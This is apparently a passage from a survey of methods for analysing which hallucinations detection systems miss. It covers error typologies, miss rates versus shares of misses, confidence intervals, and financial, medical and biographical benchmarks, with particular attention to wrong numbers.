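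Peisakhovsky and colleagues kept the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors but applied it directly to misses. They asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) to list every error in a summary. For each model, they randomly sampled 150 errors missing from its lists and checked by hand that it had really missed them. They then sorted these misses into four types, which they illustrated with a source text about the Japanese probe Hayabusa2. The text describes a "groundbreaking mission" in which the probe landed on an unnamed asteroid and later returned samples to Earth.

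| Type | Definition | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic Correct | Adds information that is not in the source but is true | The asteroid was Ryugu |
| Extrinsic Wrong | Adds information that is not in the source and is false | The asteroid was Bennu |
| Intrinsic Alteration | Changes information from the source | The probe "will return" the samples, although it already has |
| Intrinsic Composition | Combines correct facts from the source wrongly | The research was "groundbreaking", a word the source uses for the mission |

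Of GPT-4o's 150 misses, 102 (68%) were Extrinsic Correct, 17 (11%) were Extrinsic Wrong, and the other 31 (21%) were intrinsic. Extrinsic Correct was also the most common type for the other three models. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suspected that models miss these additions because they match facts the models have already learned, and later tested this.

The team reported a kappa of 0.73 for agreement on whether a proposed error was real, but no agreement figure for sorting errors into the four types. This matters little for the main finding, because coders would have to move at least 28 of the 102 Extrinsic Correct misses to other types before that type fell below half of GPT-4o's total. The comparison between the smaller types is more sensitive to coding changes, since moving seven misses from intrinsic to Extrinsic Wrong would make the two equal.

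The boundary between the intrinsic types is particularly unclear. In another of the team's examples, the source gives Neil Armstrong's age as 38 and Buzz Aldrin's as 39, but the summary gives both ages as 39. Under the definitions, one coder could correctly call this an alteration of Armstrong's age, and another could correctly call it a composition, because the summary assigns Aldrin's age to Armstrong.

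This example also shows why FINAL's types can't be used to measure how often detectors miss wrong numbers. A wrong number may be an alteration, a composition or, if the source gives no number, an Extrinsic Wrong addition, so wrong numbers have to be coded separately.

The team classified false alarms by the model's mistake rather than by the claim. This makes sense because a model describes the supposed error when it raises a false alarm, but leaves no description when it misses a real error. They read 100 false alarms per model and found five types: overlooking a statement in the source, missing a simple deduction, treating an omission from the summary as an error, reading the wording too literally, and inventing a problem. Missed deductions and omissions were the most common.

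### Describing what the detector did

When a detector explains its verdicts, an analyst has more evidence for sorting its errors. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small, one-billion-parameter verifier to write a short explanation before each verdict. They sorted its errors on general, scientific and mathematical claims. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes what appears to be the same verifier and adds a few figures. The table combines the two papers' results and shows whether each error type consists of misses or false alarms.

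| Type | What the verifier did | Misses or false alarms | Reported shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical Overlap Bias | Accepted a claim because its words resembled the source | Misses | 5.3% of all general examples; 3.9% of mathematical errors |
| Overcautiousness | Rejected a claim because the source did not state every part explicitly | False alarms | 41.4% of scientific errors; 25.0% of mathematical errors |
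| Insufficient Aggregation | Failed to combine several sentences | Either | 4.6% of all general examples; 22.7% of mathematical errors |
| Negation/Temporal Confusion | Mishandled a negation or the order of events | Either | 32.8% of scientific errors; 0.9% of mathematical errors |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | Understood the problem but calculated wrongly | Either | 43.2% of mathematical errors |
| Hallucinated Justification | Gave confident reasons that the source did not support | Either | About 4% of mathematical errors, by subtraction |

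Lexical Overlap Bias is the only error type that consists entirely of misses, which *ThinknCheck* calls "false positives" because it treats "supported" as the positive class. At least 41% of the scientific errors were false alarms, so the overall share of each type is a poor guide to which false claims the verifier accepts. The one example of an arithmetic error is also a false alarm, in which the verifier rejected the correct claim that Janet makes $18 a day at a farmers' market. The same poor arithmetic could also lead it to accept a wrong total. Anyone using this typology to study misses would first have to separate them from false alarms.

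The percentages for general claims are shares of all examples, while most of the others are shares of errors, so they are not directly comparable. The verifier's balanced accuracy on general claims was 78%. If about 22% of its verdicts were wrong, Lexical Overlap Bias made up roughly a quarter of its errors and Insufficient Aggregation about a fifth. On this rough estimate, Lexical Overlap Bias is the most common type, but Rao and Callison-Burch overstate its share when they say it "dominates".

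The types also overlap. For example, a verifier might accept the claim that a drug reduced pain when the source says it did not. This could be Lexical Overlap Bias, because nearly all the words match, or Negation/Temporal Confusion, because the verifier failed to account for "not". If the verifier's explanation misquotes the source, Hallucinated Justification fits as well. Coders need a rule for which type takes priority, or permission to assign more than one.

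Another weakness is that the types are named after causes, which the analyst has to infer from the output. The example of Lexical Overlap Bias is a claim about what the football manager Roberto Martinez thought of a refereeing decision. According to the accompanying analysis, the verifier matched phrases without checking whether the source supported the claim, but the false detail isn't identified. High overlap alone can't establish the cause, because true claims often share many words with their source too.

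*ThinknCheck* provides some indirect evidence that word matching is a problem. Rao and colleagues divided the verifier's explanations into ten groups by length. The verifier accepted claims too readily when its explanation was very short and rejected them too readily when it was very long. The misses they attributed to word matching tended to come with short explanations, though they caution that length may simply reflect how difficult a claim is. They also trained a version of the verifier with rewards for correct verdicts and proper formatting, and found in a manual check that this version often accepted claims that repeated phrases from the source.

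### When a language model explains the errors

Rao and Callison-Burch also studied what kinds of reasoning the test sets require. They had GPT-4o-mini judge about 30,400 claims from nine datasets and explain each verdict. They kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the human label, and reviewed a sample of 1,000 by hand. In these they found six patterns:

- **Direct extraction:** finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim.
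- **Nuance and implication:** accepting indirect support, such as a reviewer's praise for shrimp "you could really sink your teeth into" as evidence of fresh ingredients.
- **Absence of evidence:** noting that the source lacks the necessary information.
- **Synthesis:** combining several passages, such as separate complaints about a restaurant's food.
- **Scope mismatch:** finding that a claim goes further than the source, as when the source covers energy conservation but the claim adds mass conservation.
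- **Step-by-step verification:** checking each part of a procedure, such as a recipe.

Direct extraction was by far the most common, and step-by-step verification was rare, reaching about 0.9% in the dataset that used it most. Error analyses based on these datasets may therefore understate a detector's inability to combine sentences, because this weakness causes few misses when the test claims seldom require combining them. Explanations based on absence of evidence ranged from less than 1% of one dataset to more than 70% of another.

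These patterns describe how GPT-4o-mini justified its verdicts, which may differ from the reasoning the claims require. The filter removed about 21% of the examples, all cases where the model disagreed with the human label. If the model is worse at combining sentences or calculating, the filter will have removed more of the examples that need those skills, making such examples look rarer than they are. The paper also counts 27,988 instances of direct extraction in 24,100 explanations, which is puzzling because its reviewers were supposed to identify one main pattern in each.

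An explanation may not show how a model reached its verdict. In the paper's opening example, the source says that water boils at 212°F and the claim says 100°C. The small verifier correctly accepts the claim, but its explanation first equates 100°C with 100°F and then with 212°F. A coder who trusted the explanation would have to decide which of the two statements had produced the verdict.

Some developers also let a language model propose the error categories, as was done for CoSineVerifier, a program that checks answers to scientific questions. This saves time, but a model told that a verdict was wrong can nearly always suggest a plausible reason, and plausible reasons are easy to group into neat categories. If the same model then sorts the cases, consistent results show only that it applies the categories the same way each time. Having two people code a fresh sample would test whether others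 can apply them too, but even close agreement would not prove that the named causes are the real ones.

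## Counting misses: the share of each type and its miss rate

After sorting the misses into types, an engineer can calculate two measures for each type. The share of misses is the fraction of all misses that belong to that type. The miss rate is the fraction of that type's hallucinations that the detector accepts. The two measures can rank the types differently.

### Half the misses, but a low miss rate

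Take an invented test set with 1,000 hallucinations of three types.

| Type | Hallucinations | Misses | Miss rate | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | 500 | 50 | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong number | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Unsupported addition | 400 | 20 | 5% | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

For a type t with N_t hallucinations and M_t misses, out of M misses in all,

miss rate = M_t / N_t

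share of misses = M_t / M.

Entity errors make up half of the misses, yet the detector catches nine out of ten of them. It is three times as likely to accept a wrong number. Wrong numbers produce fewer misses only because the test set has a fifth as many of them. In general,

share of misses = share of hallucinations × (miss rate of the type / overall miss rate).

Wrong numbers are 10% of the hallucinations and have three times the overall miss rate, so they are 30% of the misses.

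The share of misses shows which errors most often get past the detector, and so where the same proportional improvement would help most. Halving the miss rate for entities would prevent 25 misses in this test set, while halving it for numbers would prevent 15. The miss rate shows how often the detector misses each type of error, which is more useful for predicting how it will do elsewhere. Suppose a bank uses the same detector on 1,000 hallucinations, of which 500 are wrong numbers, 100 are wrong entities and 400 are additions. If the miss rates stay the same, it will miss 180 hallucinations, including 150 wrong numbers. Neither measure accounts for harm, and one wrong dose may matter more than ten wrong job titles.

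Miss rates take more work than shares, because an analyst has to sort the caught hallucinations by type as well as the missed ones. Sorting only the misses gives each type's share of them. For example, 68% of the GPT-4o misses that Peisakhovsky and colleagues sampled were true additions. That share would suggest that GPT-4o missed true additions unusually often if they made up only 20% of all the errors in the test set, but not if they made up 68%.

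Shares also depend heavily on how a test set was made. Belikova and Rykov distinguish natural errors, errors that researchers provoke (for instance, by withholding text the model needs), and errors that researchers insert. Provoked errors over-represent the types that the provocation tends to cause, and researchers choose the mix of inserted errors. Shares of misses from either kind of test set are a poor guide to real use until researchers reweight them by how common each error type is in practice.

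In practice, too, the error type with the highest miss rate may not account for the most misses. *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to insert a small factual error into each of 646 medical answers, and measured how often a detector with access to evidence caught each type. Swapped entities and terms were 54% of the errors and had a miss rate of 34%, which works out to about 59% of all misses. Flipped negations, such as "without head injuries" for "with head injuries", had the highest miss rate, 41%, but were only 11% of the errors and about 14% of the misses.

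### How far to trust a small sample

If an engineer sorts 150 misses and finds that 60 are wrong numbers, the share is 40%. Another 150 misses from the same detector would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here gives 40% ± 8 points, or about 32% to 48%. If the next most common type accounts for 50 of the 150 misses, its interval runs from about 26% to 41%. The two intervals overlap so much that the engineer can't be confident which type is really more common.

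The formula works badly for rare types. If a detector misses none of 20 date errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 cases had proved the detector perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results whose true rates they knew. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

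(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 0 misses in 20 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. For 60 misses in 150 cases, it is almost the same as the simple interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

Such intervals make some of the rankings in *MedFabric* less certain. Reversed directions, such as "higher" for "lower", had the lowest miss rate, 18%. But they were only 2.6% of the errors, or about 17 cases, so the interval runs from roughly 6% to 41%. For flipped negations, with perhaps 60 cases, the interval runs from about 30% to 54%, which includes the 34% miss rate for swapped entities. Kwok and colleagues may well be right that negations are the hardest type, but these data aren't enough to confirm it.

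An interval also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten errors in answers about the same document may all be hard to detect for the same reason, in which case they provide less information than ten errors about ten documents. An interval accounts only for sampling error, not for vague categories. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) warned in *Errudite* that sorting a small sample of errors by hand into subjective categories can give biased and incomplete conclusions.

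### Nine types of error in financial answers

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an unusually full breakdown of misses by type. The study used PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to PHANTOM's makers, 81% of its hallucinations misrepresent the source, so it has few examples of other errors. Chen, Zhu and Wang took 454 of its questions and had a language model write nine hallucinated answers to each, one for each type they wanted to study.

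Four of the nine types cover wrong or invented entities, numbers, times and regulations. An "unsupported inference" adds a new claim to an otherwise sound answer, and "instruction drift" changes the answer's existing content. Two more types, "reasoning errors" and "reasoning hallucinations", have similar names and are hard to tell apart. The ninth type imitates PHANTOM's own hallucinations.

A model that is asked for a hallucination sometimes writes a correct answer instead, so a separate check determined whether each answer was actually hallucinated. Of 4,085 usable attempts, 3,654 produced hallucinations and the other 431 produced sound answers. For each type requested, at least 95% of the hallucinated answers were of that type.

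An LLM-based detector then judged every answer and assigned a type to each one it rejected. The last two columns below are calculated from the published miss rates.

| Type | Landed | Miss rate | Misses | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-style | 301 | 46.8% | 141 | 18% |
| Reasoning error | 400 | 38.2% | 153 | 19% |
| Instruction drift | 396 | 28.5% | 113 | 14% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4% | 120 | 15% |
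| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 23.6% | 107 | 13% |
| Entity | 357 | 17.6% | 63 | 8% |
| Time | 441 | 11.1% | 49 | 6% |
| Number | 400 | 6.8% | 27 | 3% |
| Regulation | 452 | 5.3% | 24 | 3% |

The PHANTOM-style answers had the highest miss rate, but reasoning errors produced the most misses because more of the attempts to create them succeeded. The large differences in the table are well beyond chance. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 4% to 8% for regulations and 41% to 52% for PHANTOM-style answers. The shares mostly reflect the decision to make 454 attempts at each type, and real answers about filings would have a different mix.

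The detector never used the label "instruction drift", and it used "reasoning hallucination" only twice, both times wrongly. It labelled two thirds of the reasoning hallucinations as unsupported inferences, which are at least a similar type of error. Its labels for instruction drift were more scattered, with 24% labelled as number errors and 19% as time errors. Chen, Zhu and Wang suspect that the detector's prompt left out the two labels, and they consider checking this the most valuable fix available. Fixing the prompt would probably improve the labels more than it would reduce the misses, because the detector already rejected 71.5% of the instruction drift and 76.4% of the reasoning hallucinations, close to its overall rate of 78%.

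Input length made no measurable difference to the miss rate. Chen, Zhu and Wang divided the hallucinations into four equal groups by source length, and again by question length, and the miss rate was between 19% and 24% in every group. This is surprising because PHANTOM had found that detection gets worse as the source gets longer.

Some questions seemed harder than others. The detector caught every landed hallucination for 80 of the 454 questions and missed every one for four. With about eight hallucinations per question and the miss rates in the table, chance alone would produce around 60 questions with no misses, but almost never one with every hallucination missed. The four questions are therefore worth examining more closely.

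### Larger changes, more misses

The most unexpected result is that missed hallucinated answers were further from the correct answer or from the source than caught ones, wherever the two groups differed. Chen, Zhu and Wang compared the groups within each type, using measures such as the number of word edits needed to turn the hallucinated answer into the correct one and the proportion of words the two share. They report this pattern for seven of the nine types, although only five pass the strict threshold they set to allow for testing many features at once.

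The detector missed PHANTOM-style answers and reasoning hallucinations more often than number and entity errors. Number and entity errors averaged about 50 words and shared most of them with the correct answer. The other two types averaged almost 90 words and shared far fewer.

Keeping the correct answer's numbers had opposite effects on detection in two types of hallucination. In instruction drift, missed answers kept more of these numbers than caught ones did, perhaps because the familiar figures made the altered text around them harder to notice. In unsupported inferences, caught answers kept more of them, and an added claim may be easier to notice when the rest of the answer is intact.

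Some misses among heavily rewritten answers may also be label errors, where the answer was not actually hallucinated. A long, loose paraphrase is harder than a changed number for both the verification step and the detector to check. PHANTOM-style answers had the lowest landing rate and the highest miss rate, so a sample of those misses would be a good place to look for label errors.

### The two-stage detector

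Chen, Zhu and Wang used these findings to write a new prompt, which has the detector first decide whether an answer is hallucinated and pick one of eight types only if it is. The accuracy of its accept-or-reject verdicts rose from 80.2% to 95.6%, and the accuracy of its type labels rose from 44.7% to 56.1%.

The gain in verdicts is hard to interpret, for three reasons. The most serious is that the paper describes the new prompt as judging each answer against the question, the source and the correct answer. In actual use the detector would have no correct answer, because a system that had one would not need the hallucinated one. The paper doesn't say whether the original detector also saw the correct answer. If it didn't, some or all of the improvement may come from this extra information. If it did, the comparison is fairer, but neither score predicts how well the detector would do with only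 a filing. Access to the correct answer would also help explain why the length of the filing made no difference.

The evaluation also reuses the examples that guided the redesign. A prompt written to fix particular errors will usually do better on those errors than on new ones, and Chen, Zhu and Wang say the improvements need to be validated on held-out data.

Hallucinated answers made up 89% of the test, so a program that rejected everything would score 89%, well above the original detector. Judging by its published figures, the original was right about roughly 97% of the sound answers, which means its low score came almost entirely from misses. A prompt that merely made it more suspicious would have raised its accuracy. The new detector does miss fewer hallucinations. It made about 181 wrong verdicts, so it missed at most 5% of them. But there is no separate figure for false alarms, and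 with only 431 sound answers, even a few dozen would be a high rate.

The comparison by type adds little, because some of its "before" figures contradict the miss rates reported elsewhere in the paper. For example, it shows the original detector catching 100% of errors of time, although the miss rate for that type was 11.1%.

The new type labels are still weak on the same types as the old ones. The detector correctly named 45% of the reasoning hallucinations, 16% of the reasoning errors and 9% of the instruction drift. It could not name any PHANTOM-style answers because the new prompt has no label for them. Using these labels to count misses or catches by type would give badly distorted rates.

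### Are errors close to the truth harder to catch?

Some research suggests that detectors miss small errors more often than large ones. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct and a hallucinated answer. To grade the hallucinated answers by difficulty, the paper had three language models choose the more accurate answer in each pair. A hallucinated answer was "hard" if it fooled all three models and "easy" if it fooled only one. GPT-4o, which was not one of the three, scored an F1 of 0.84 on the easy answers and 0.63 on the hard ones. With the relevant medical text supplied, the scores were 0.95 and 0.81.

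To see why some wrong answers were hard to detect, Pandit and colleagues generated 50 wrong answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. The groups that fooled the models were only slightly closer to the correct answer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.715, compared with 0.696 for the other groups (the maximum is 1). The difference is statistically significant but far too small to predict which answers will fool a model.

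Other results fit neither pattern neatly. Kwok and colleagues found no correlation between the number of words changed and the chance of detection. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, when checking reasoning steps, caught every major rewrite but only 81% of moderate ones. Moderate rewrites were also harder for it to catch than changes to a single number or operator. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that all the detectors it tested, which use a model's internal activations, did better on more severe factual errors.

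Differences in how researchers built these tests could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a filing states that revenue rose 5% to $42 million, and a detector has to judge three invented answers:

- Revenue rose 5% to $44 million.
- Sales grew modestly as customers in Asia renewed their contracts, which management expects to continue.
- Revenue rose 5,000% to $42 trillion.

A detector without the filing cannot identify $44 million as wrong, but it can reject $42 trillion as absurd. If its test set contains only the first and third answers, errors close to the truth will look harder to detect. A detector with the filing can compare $44 million with $42 million directly, but to reject the second answer, it has to establish that nothing in a long document supports the claims about Asia and the contracts. If its test set contains the first two answers, errors close to the truth will look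 easier to detect. This effect would be stronger if the detector were also given the correct answer, since a single changed figure stands out when everything else matches.

The two main studies differ in what the models could check answers against. The models that graded the answers in *MedHallu* had to choose without the medical text, while the financial detector judged answers against a source and possibly against the correct answer. How researchers select errors also matters. Pandit and colleagues favored wrong answers that had already fooled at least one model, and Kwok and colleagues kept only those that an LLM judge had preferred to the correct answer. Both methods remove many obvious errors, which could hide a relationship between size and difficulty. Chen, Zhu and Wang kept every answer that contained the intended error.

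"Close to the truth" also has more than one meaning. Changing "with" to "without" edits one word but reverses the claim, while a long paraphrase can change nearly every word and introduce only one small error. Ranking errors by the number of words changed will therefore often give a different order than ranking them by how plausible they sound. A fair test would give one detector the same errors with and without the source, and measure both the number of words changed and how plausible each error sounds.

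The type of error may matter more than its subtlety. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) evaluates a tagger on RAGTruth, whose annotators marked errors as evident or subtle. The tagger's recall was 76% for evident additions and 83% for subtle ones, but only 16% for evident contradictions and 18% for subtle ones. Its developers suggest that additions are easier to spot because they contain information absent from the source.

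### Detection rates of models from 2026

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 14 language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the HaluCheck benchmark. In its main text task, a model reads a Wikipedia passage or an answer to a question, in English or Chinese, and decides whether it contains false information. The model gets no source, so the task tests its knowledge more than its ability to compare a claim with a document. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 85% of the time. Most of the other models scored between 53% and 72%, and guessing would score 50%.

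Language models inserted the errors at three levels of subtlety. An obvious error might turn an Israeli music duo into a Norwegian one, and a subtle error might change a song's 29 weeks in the charts to 28. Across the 14 models, recall averaged 87.5% for passages with obvious errors, 76.7% for those with moderate errors and 81.6% for those with subtle errors. These figures slightly overstate how many errors the models caught, because Qiu and colleagues gave half credit when a model answered "uncertain".

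Subtle errors probably appeared easier to detect than moderate ones because some of the subtle passages had an additional invented detail, such as a quotation from *Variety* magazine about the song. A model that misses the wrong number of weeks can still reject the passage because of the quotation. The three levels therefore differ in the number and kind of errors as well as in subtlety. The text errors were also of three types (misattributed facts, wrong numbers and invented details), but the published recall figures do not separate them.

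For agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, recall did differ by type of error. It averaged 83.9% when the agent misread a tool's output, 82.4% when it called a tool wrongly, and 73.3% when it made up a premise while planning. One possible reason is that an invented premise, unlike a misread output, may not contradict anything on the record.

Even so, the 14 models could barely tell good records from bad ones in Chinese. They averaged 51% accuracy, where guessing would get about 50% because half of the records were good.

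## Right entity, wrong number

One source text in RAGTruth describes an illness that affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew. A language model's answer changes this to "100 passengers and 5 crew." Both figures and both groups appear in the source, but 100 is the total number of people affected, so the answer implies a total of 105.

RAGTruth's original annotators did not mark the error, and Yu and colleagues added it when they re-annotated the test set. They classed it as a numeric or logical inconsistency, a category that accounts for 900 of the 3,540 unsupported spans they added. Only unsupported generalizations were more common, with 1,367. These are errors that human annotators missed, and detectors may miss different ones. A language model had flagged all of these answers before the researchers reviewed them, although not necessarily because of the number.

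A detector that looked up each figure in the source would miss the passengers error, because it would find both 100 and 5. A pipeline that first split the answer into sub-claims would get "the illness affected 100 passengers", which is easier to check against "95 passengers".

### Five kinds of number error

A claim can get a number wrong in at least four ways besides attaching a correct value to the wrong group. The revenue and gross margin examples below come from *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which describes a system that checks answers about company filings. The example with millions and billions is invented.

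| Kind of error | Source | Claim | What the detector has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed value | Revenue was $38.7 billion | Revenue was $42.3 billion | Compare two figures for the same quantity |
| Right value, wrong thing | 100 people: 95 passengers and 5 crew | 100 passengers and 5 crew | Work out what each figure counts |
| Wrong unit or scale | A loss of $42 million | A loss of $42 billion | Convert both figures to the same unit |
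| Wrong period | Revenue declined in the second quarter | Revenue declined in the third quarter | Match the date as well as the event |
| Wrong computed figure | Accounts that give a gross margin of 58.1% | Gross margin was 62.4% | Find the inputs, choose a formula and calculate |

A changed value should be the easiest error to check, because once the detector has found the right sentence or table cell, it only has to compare two figures. But to catch the error, a classifier that scores the whole sentence has to let one figure outweigh the other words, nearly all of which match the source. It might miss the error because of this word overlap, which Rao and Callison-Burch blame for many of their verifier's misses, or because it gives a single token too little weight. Both explanations are conjectures. Testing either would require pairs of claims that differ only in the number, and neither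 Rao and Callison-Burch nor Guo and colleagues ran such a test.

Finding a figure in the source doesn't show that a claim is correct, because the figure may belong to something else. The system built by Guo and colleagues therefore extracts the value, unit, period and entity from each numerical claim and looks for a table cell that matches all four. Checking the period should catch last year's revenue presented as this year's, a figure found in the right row of the right table because filings usually print several years side by side. The check is harder when the answer doesn't specify the period, a problem behind 19% of the system's misses.

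Units and scales can cause both misses and false alarms. A program that compares only digits will accept $42 billion for $42 million. One that compares whole strings will reject "$4,200 million" when the source has "$4.2 billion", although the amounts are equal.

A computed figure may not appear in the source at all. Gross margin, for example, is

(revenue − cost of goods sold) / revenue,

so a company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $41.9 million has a margin of 58.1%. To check such a claim, the system picks a formula from a library of 47, looks up the inputs in the tables and recalculates. It accepts a difference of up to 0.5% to allow for rounding. It can still go wrong by choosing the wrong formula or by failing to find an input.

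### Values close to the truth

Guo and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter detector on GPT-4o's verdicts and tested it on 1,200 financial answers containing 4,847 sub-claims. It caught 90.2% of the hallucinated sub-claims. Of those it missed, 38% were wrong numbers, typically reworded and close to the true value. Another 29% depended on a chain of values, and the system had retrieved only part of the evidence for that chain.

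The 38% is a share of misses, so it partly reflects how common wrong numbers were. Numerical claims made up 31% of sub-claims, and about a fifth of them were hallucinated. Guo and colleagues don't give the hallucination rate for two of their six claim types. If those two rates lie between the rate for numerical claims and the rate for regulatory claims, which was the lowest, then wrong numbers made up 30% to 36% of all hallucinations. The detector would then have missed them only slightly more often than the average hallucination. In the financial test by Chen, Zhu and Wang, wrong numbers were among the errors the detector missed least often, although it may have had the correct answer for comparison.

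The size of the error mattered more. Recall fell to 71.4% on 50 claims whose wrong value was within 5% of the true one. The misses were concentrated among percentages that were off by at most 0.3 percentage points and amounts of money that were off by at most 2%.

The exact recall is uncertain. No whole number of catches out of 50 gives 71.4%, since 35 is 70% and 36 is 72%. The published margin of ±6.3 points is also too narrow for 50 claims and would fit a sample of about 200. If the detector caught 36 of the 50, the 95% interval runs from 58% to 83%, still well below 90.2%.

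Word overlap can't explain this drop. Changing $38.7 billion to $39.1 billion alters as many words as changing it to $60 billion, so overlap alone would make the two errors equally hard to catch. Guo and colleagues attribute the misses to the model that matches claims with evidence, but they don't test this explanation separately. An exact comparison with the right table cell would have caught any difference, however small, so these claims must either not have been compared with that cell or have passed an inexact comparison. For computed figures, the allowance for rounding may be partly responsible. If the true margin is 58.1%, the allowance lets a claim of 58.3% pass.

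With a fixed tolerance rule, which limits how far a claimed figure may be from the source, the system caught 89% of the wrong values that were close to the source, but its false-alarm rate rose by 8.3 percentage points. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims, of which 800 are supported and 20 contain a value that is wrong by less than 5%. The rule would catch about 18 of the 20 instead of 14, and it would add about 66 false alarms. That is nearly 20 false alarms for each additional catch, which might be acceptable for an audited report but probably not for a chatbot.

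False alarms are hard to avoid because correct answers often round their figures, and a rule based only on the size of the difference can't distinguish a rounded figure from a slightly wrong one. About half of the detector's false alarms involved hedged language, such as "approximately" or "roughly". Another 31% involved figures that a company had later restated, so the source contained both the old and new values. Guo and colleagues also tried using the detector's confidence to pick out close values. This gave an AUROC of 0.78, meaning that a randomly chosen error would rank as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct claim 78% of the time. They recommend that a person check every number when a small error would matter.

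### When the detector has to calculate

The evidence is stronger for the need for arithmetic than for word overlap. Guo and colleagues compared their system with FActScore, an older method that splits a text into facts and checks every fact in the same way. On 200 claims about computed quantities, FActScore caught 57% of the errors and their system caught all of them. The two systems differ in whether they recalculate, but also in how they split answers, match evidence and choose a check, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from arithmetic alone, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

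The perfect score also seems unlikely to generalize. The system's F1 was 98.5% on the 200 claims but 90.2% on all the computed quantities in the same test set. In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts asked the system 1,847 questions and reported 27 hallucinations that it had missed. Just over half of these involved computed figures whose inputs were not in the passages it had retrieved. Better arithmetic would not have helped without those inputs. However, a detector that lacks the inputs should still reject the claim as unsupported, so retrieval was not the only stage at fault.

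Rao and Callison-Burch report that the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck and their own small verifier both performed close to chance on claims drawn from mathematical word problems. This is good evidence that such detectors struggle when a claim requires calculation. But calculation may be only part of the difficulty, because a detector also has to understand the word problem, and arithmetic accounted for less than half of their own verifier's mistakes on these claims.

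### Invented amounts in financial summaries

Some wrong numbers are invented for sources that contain no figures. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on financial text and had them summarize 240 passages, half of which contained no absolute figures. One of the trained models put "USD 3.3 billion" into 37% of its summaries, whatever the passage was about.

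Li and Liu counted such inventions using a detector with hand-written rules for three kinds of error. Overt errors are invented amounts with a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion". Ungrounded magnitudes are invented amounts without a marker, such as "3.3 billion". The third kind is vague claims with no basis in the passage, such as "revenue increased". Two people then independently labeled the summaries of 50 passages, and Li and Liu scored the detector on the cases where both agreed.

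| Kind of error | Errors confirmed by both annotators | Missed by the detector | Miss rate | Annotators' agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 88 | 1 | 1.1% | 0.88 |
| Ungrounded magnitude | 73 | 34 | 46.6% | 0.66 |
| Vague claim | 35 | 16 | 45.7% | 0.45 |

The miss rate of almost half for invented amounts without a currency marker seems less alarming because 32 of the 34 missed magnitudes were in summaries of passages without absolute figures. In the full experiment, the rules found no ungrounded magnitudes in summaries of such passages, but they found overt errors in at least 90% of the trained models' summaries of them. When passages did contain figures, the rules found both kinds of error equally often in these models' summaries, because they counted "USD 3.3 billion" once as an overt error and again, without "USD", as an ungrounded magnitude.

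The annotators apparently counted the same amount twice in both sorts of passage, while the rules did so only in passages that contained figures. If so, the detector had already flagged most of the 34 "missed" amounts as overt errors. Li and Liu report that the annotators disagreed with one another mostly about whether to count such amounts twice. The 46.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many invented amounts escape detection altogether. Assigning each amount to only one kind of error would have given a clearer answer.

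The miss rate for vague claims is less affected by double counting, but it is based on only 35 cases. The annotators' low agreement suggests they found it hard to decide what counted as an error. The rules also compared the claim's words with the source, not its meaning, so they would accept "revenue increased" if the passage said only that costs had increased.

### Numbers that a model repeats

A model that repeats the same invented amount across summaries would also be a problem for detectors like SelfCheckGPT, which look for disagreement between a model's answers. Cheng, Sachan and colleagues analyzed such repeated errors in 2023 for *RELIC* (2024), using biographies written by InstructGPT and an early version of ChatGPT. For each biography, they generated 20 more with the same prompt and used an entailment classifier to measure how many of the 20 supported each claim in the original.

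They took the 10% of claims labeled false that had the most support, 300 in all, and checked them by hand. More than half, 172, were true and had been mislabeled. In 46 of the remaining 128, the model had described the wrong person, for example by presenting a political activist as a musician. In the other 82, it had the right person but got a detail wrong or left it vague.

| Error when the person was right | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Total |
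|---|---|---|---|
| Vague claim | 17 | 11 | 28 |
| Other wrong detail, such as a birthplace | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Wrong number | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Out-of-date fact | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Wrong numbers made up about a quarter of the repeated errors in which the model had the right person. Cheng and colleagues did not sort the false claims that had less support, so this doesn't show that models repeat wrong numbers more than other mistakes.

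One of their examples is the claim that the actor Chadwick Boseman was born on November 29, 1977, when the year was 1976. Another is that Takeo Miki was Japan's 41st prime minister, which they correct to 66th. Miki was the 41st person to hold the office, but the official numbering counts some people more than once. A detector that accepted "41st" would therefore be wrong only under the official numbering, so checking a number can require knowing how it was counted.

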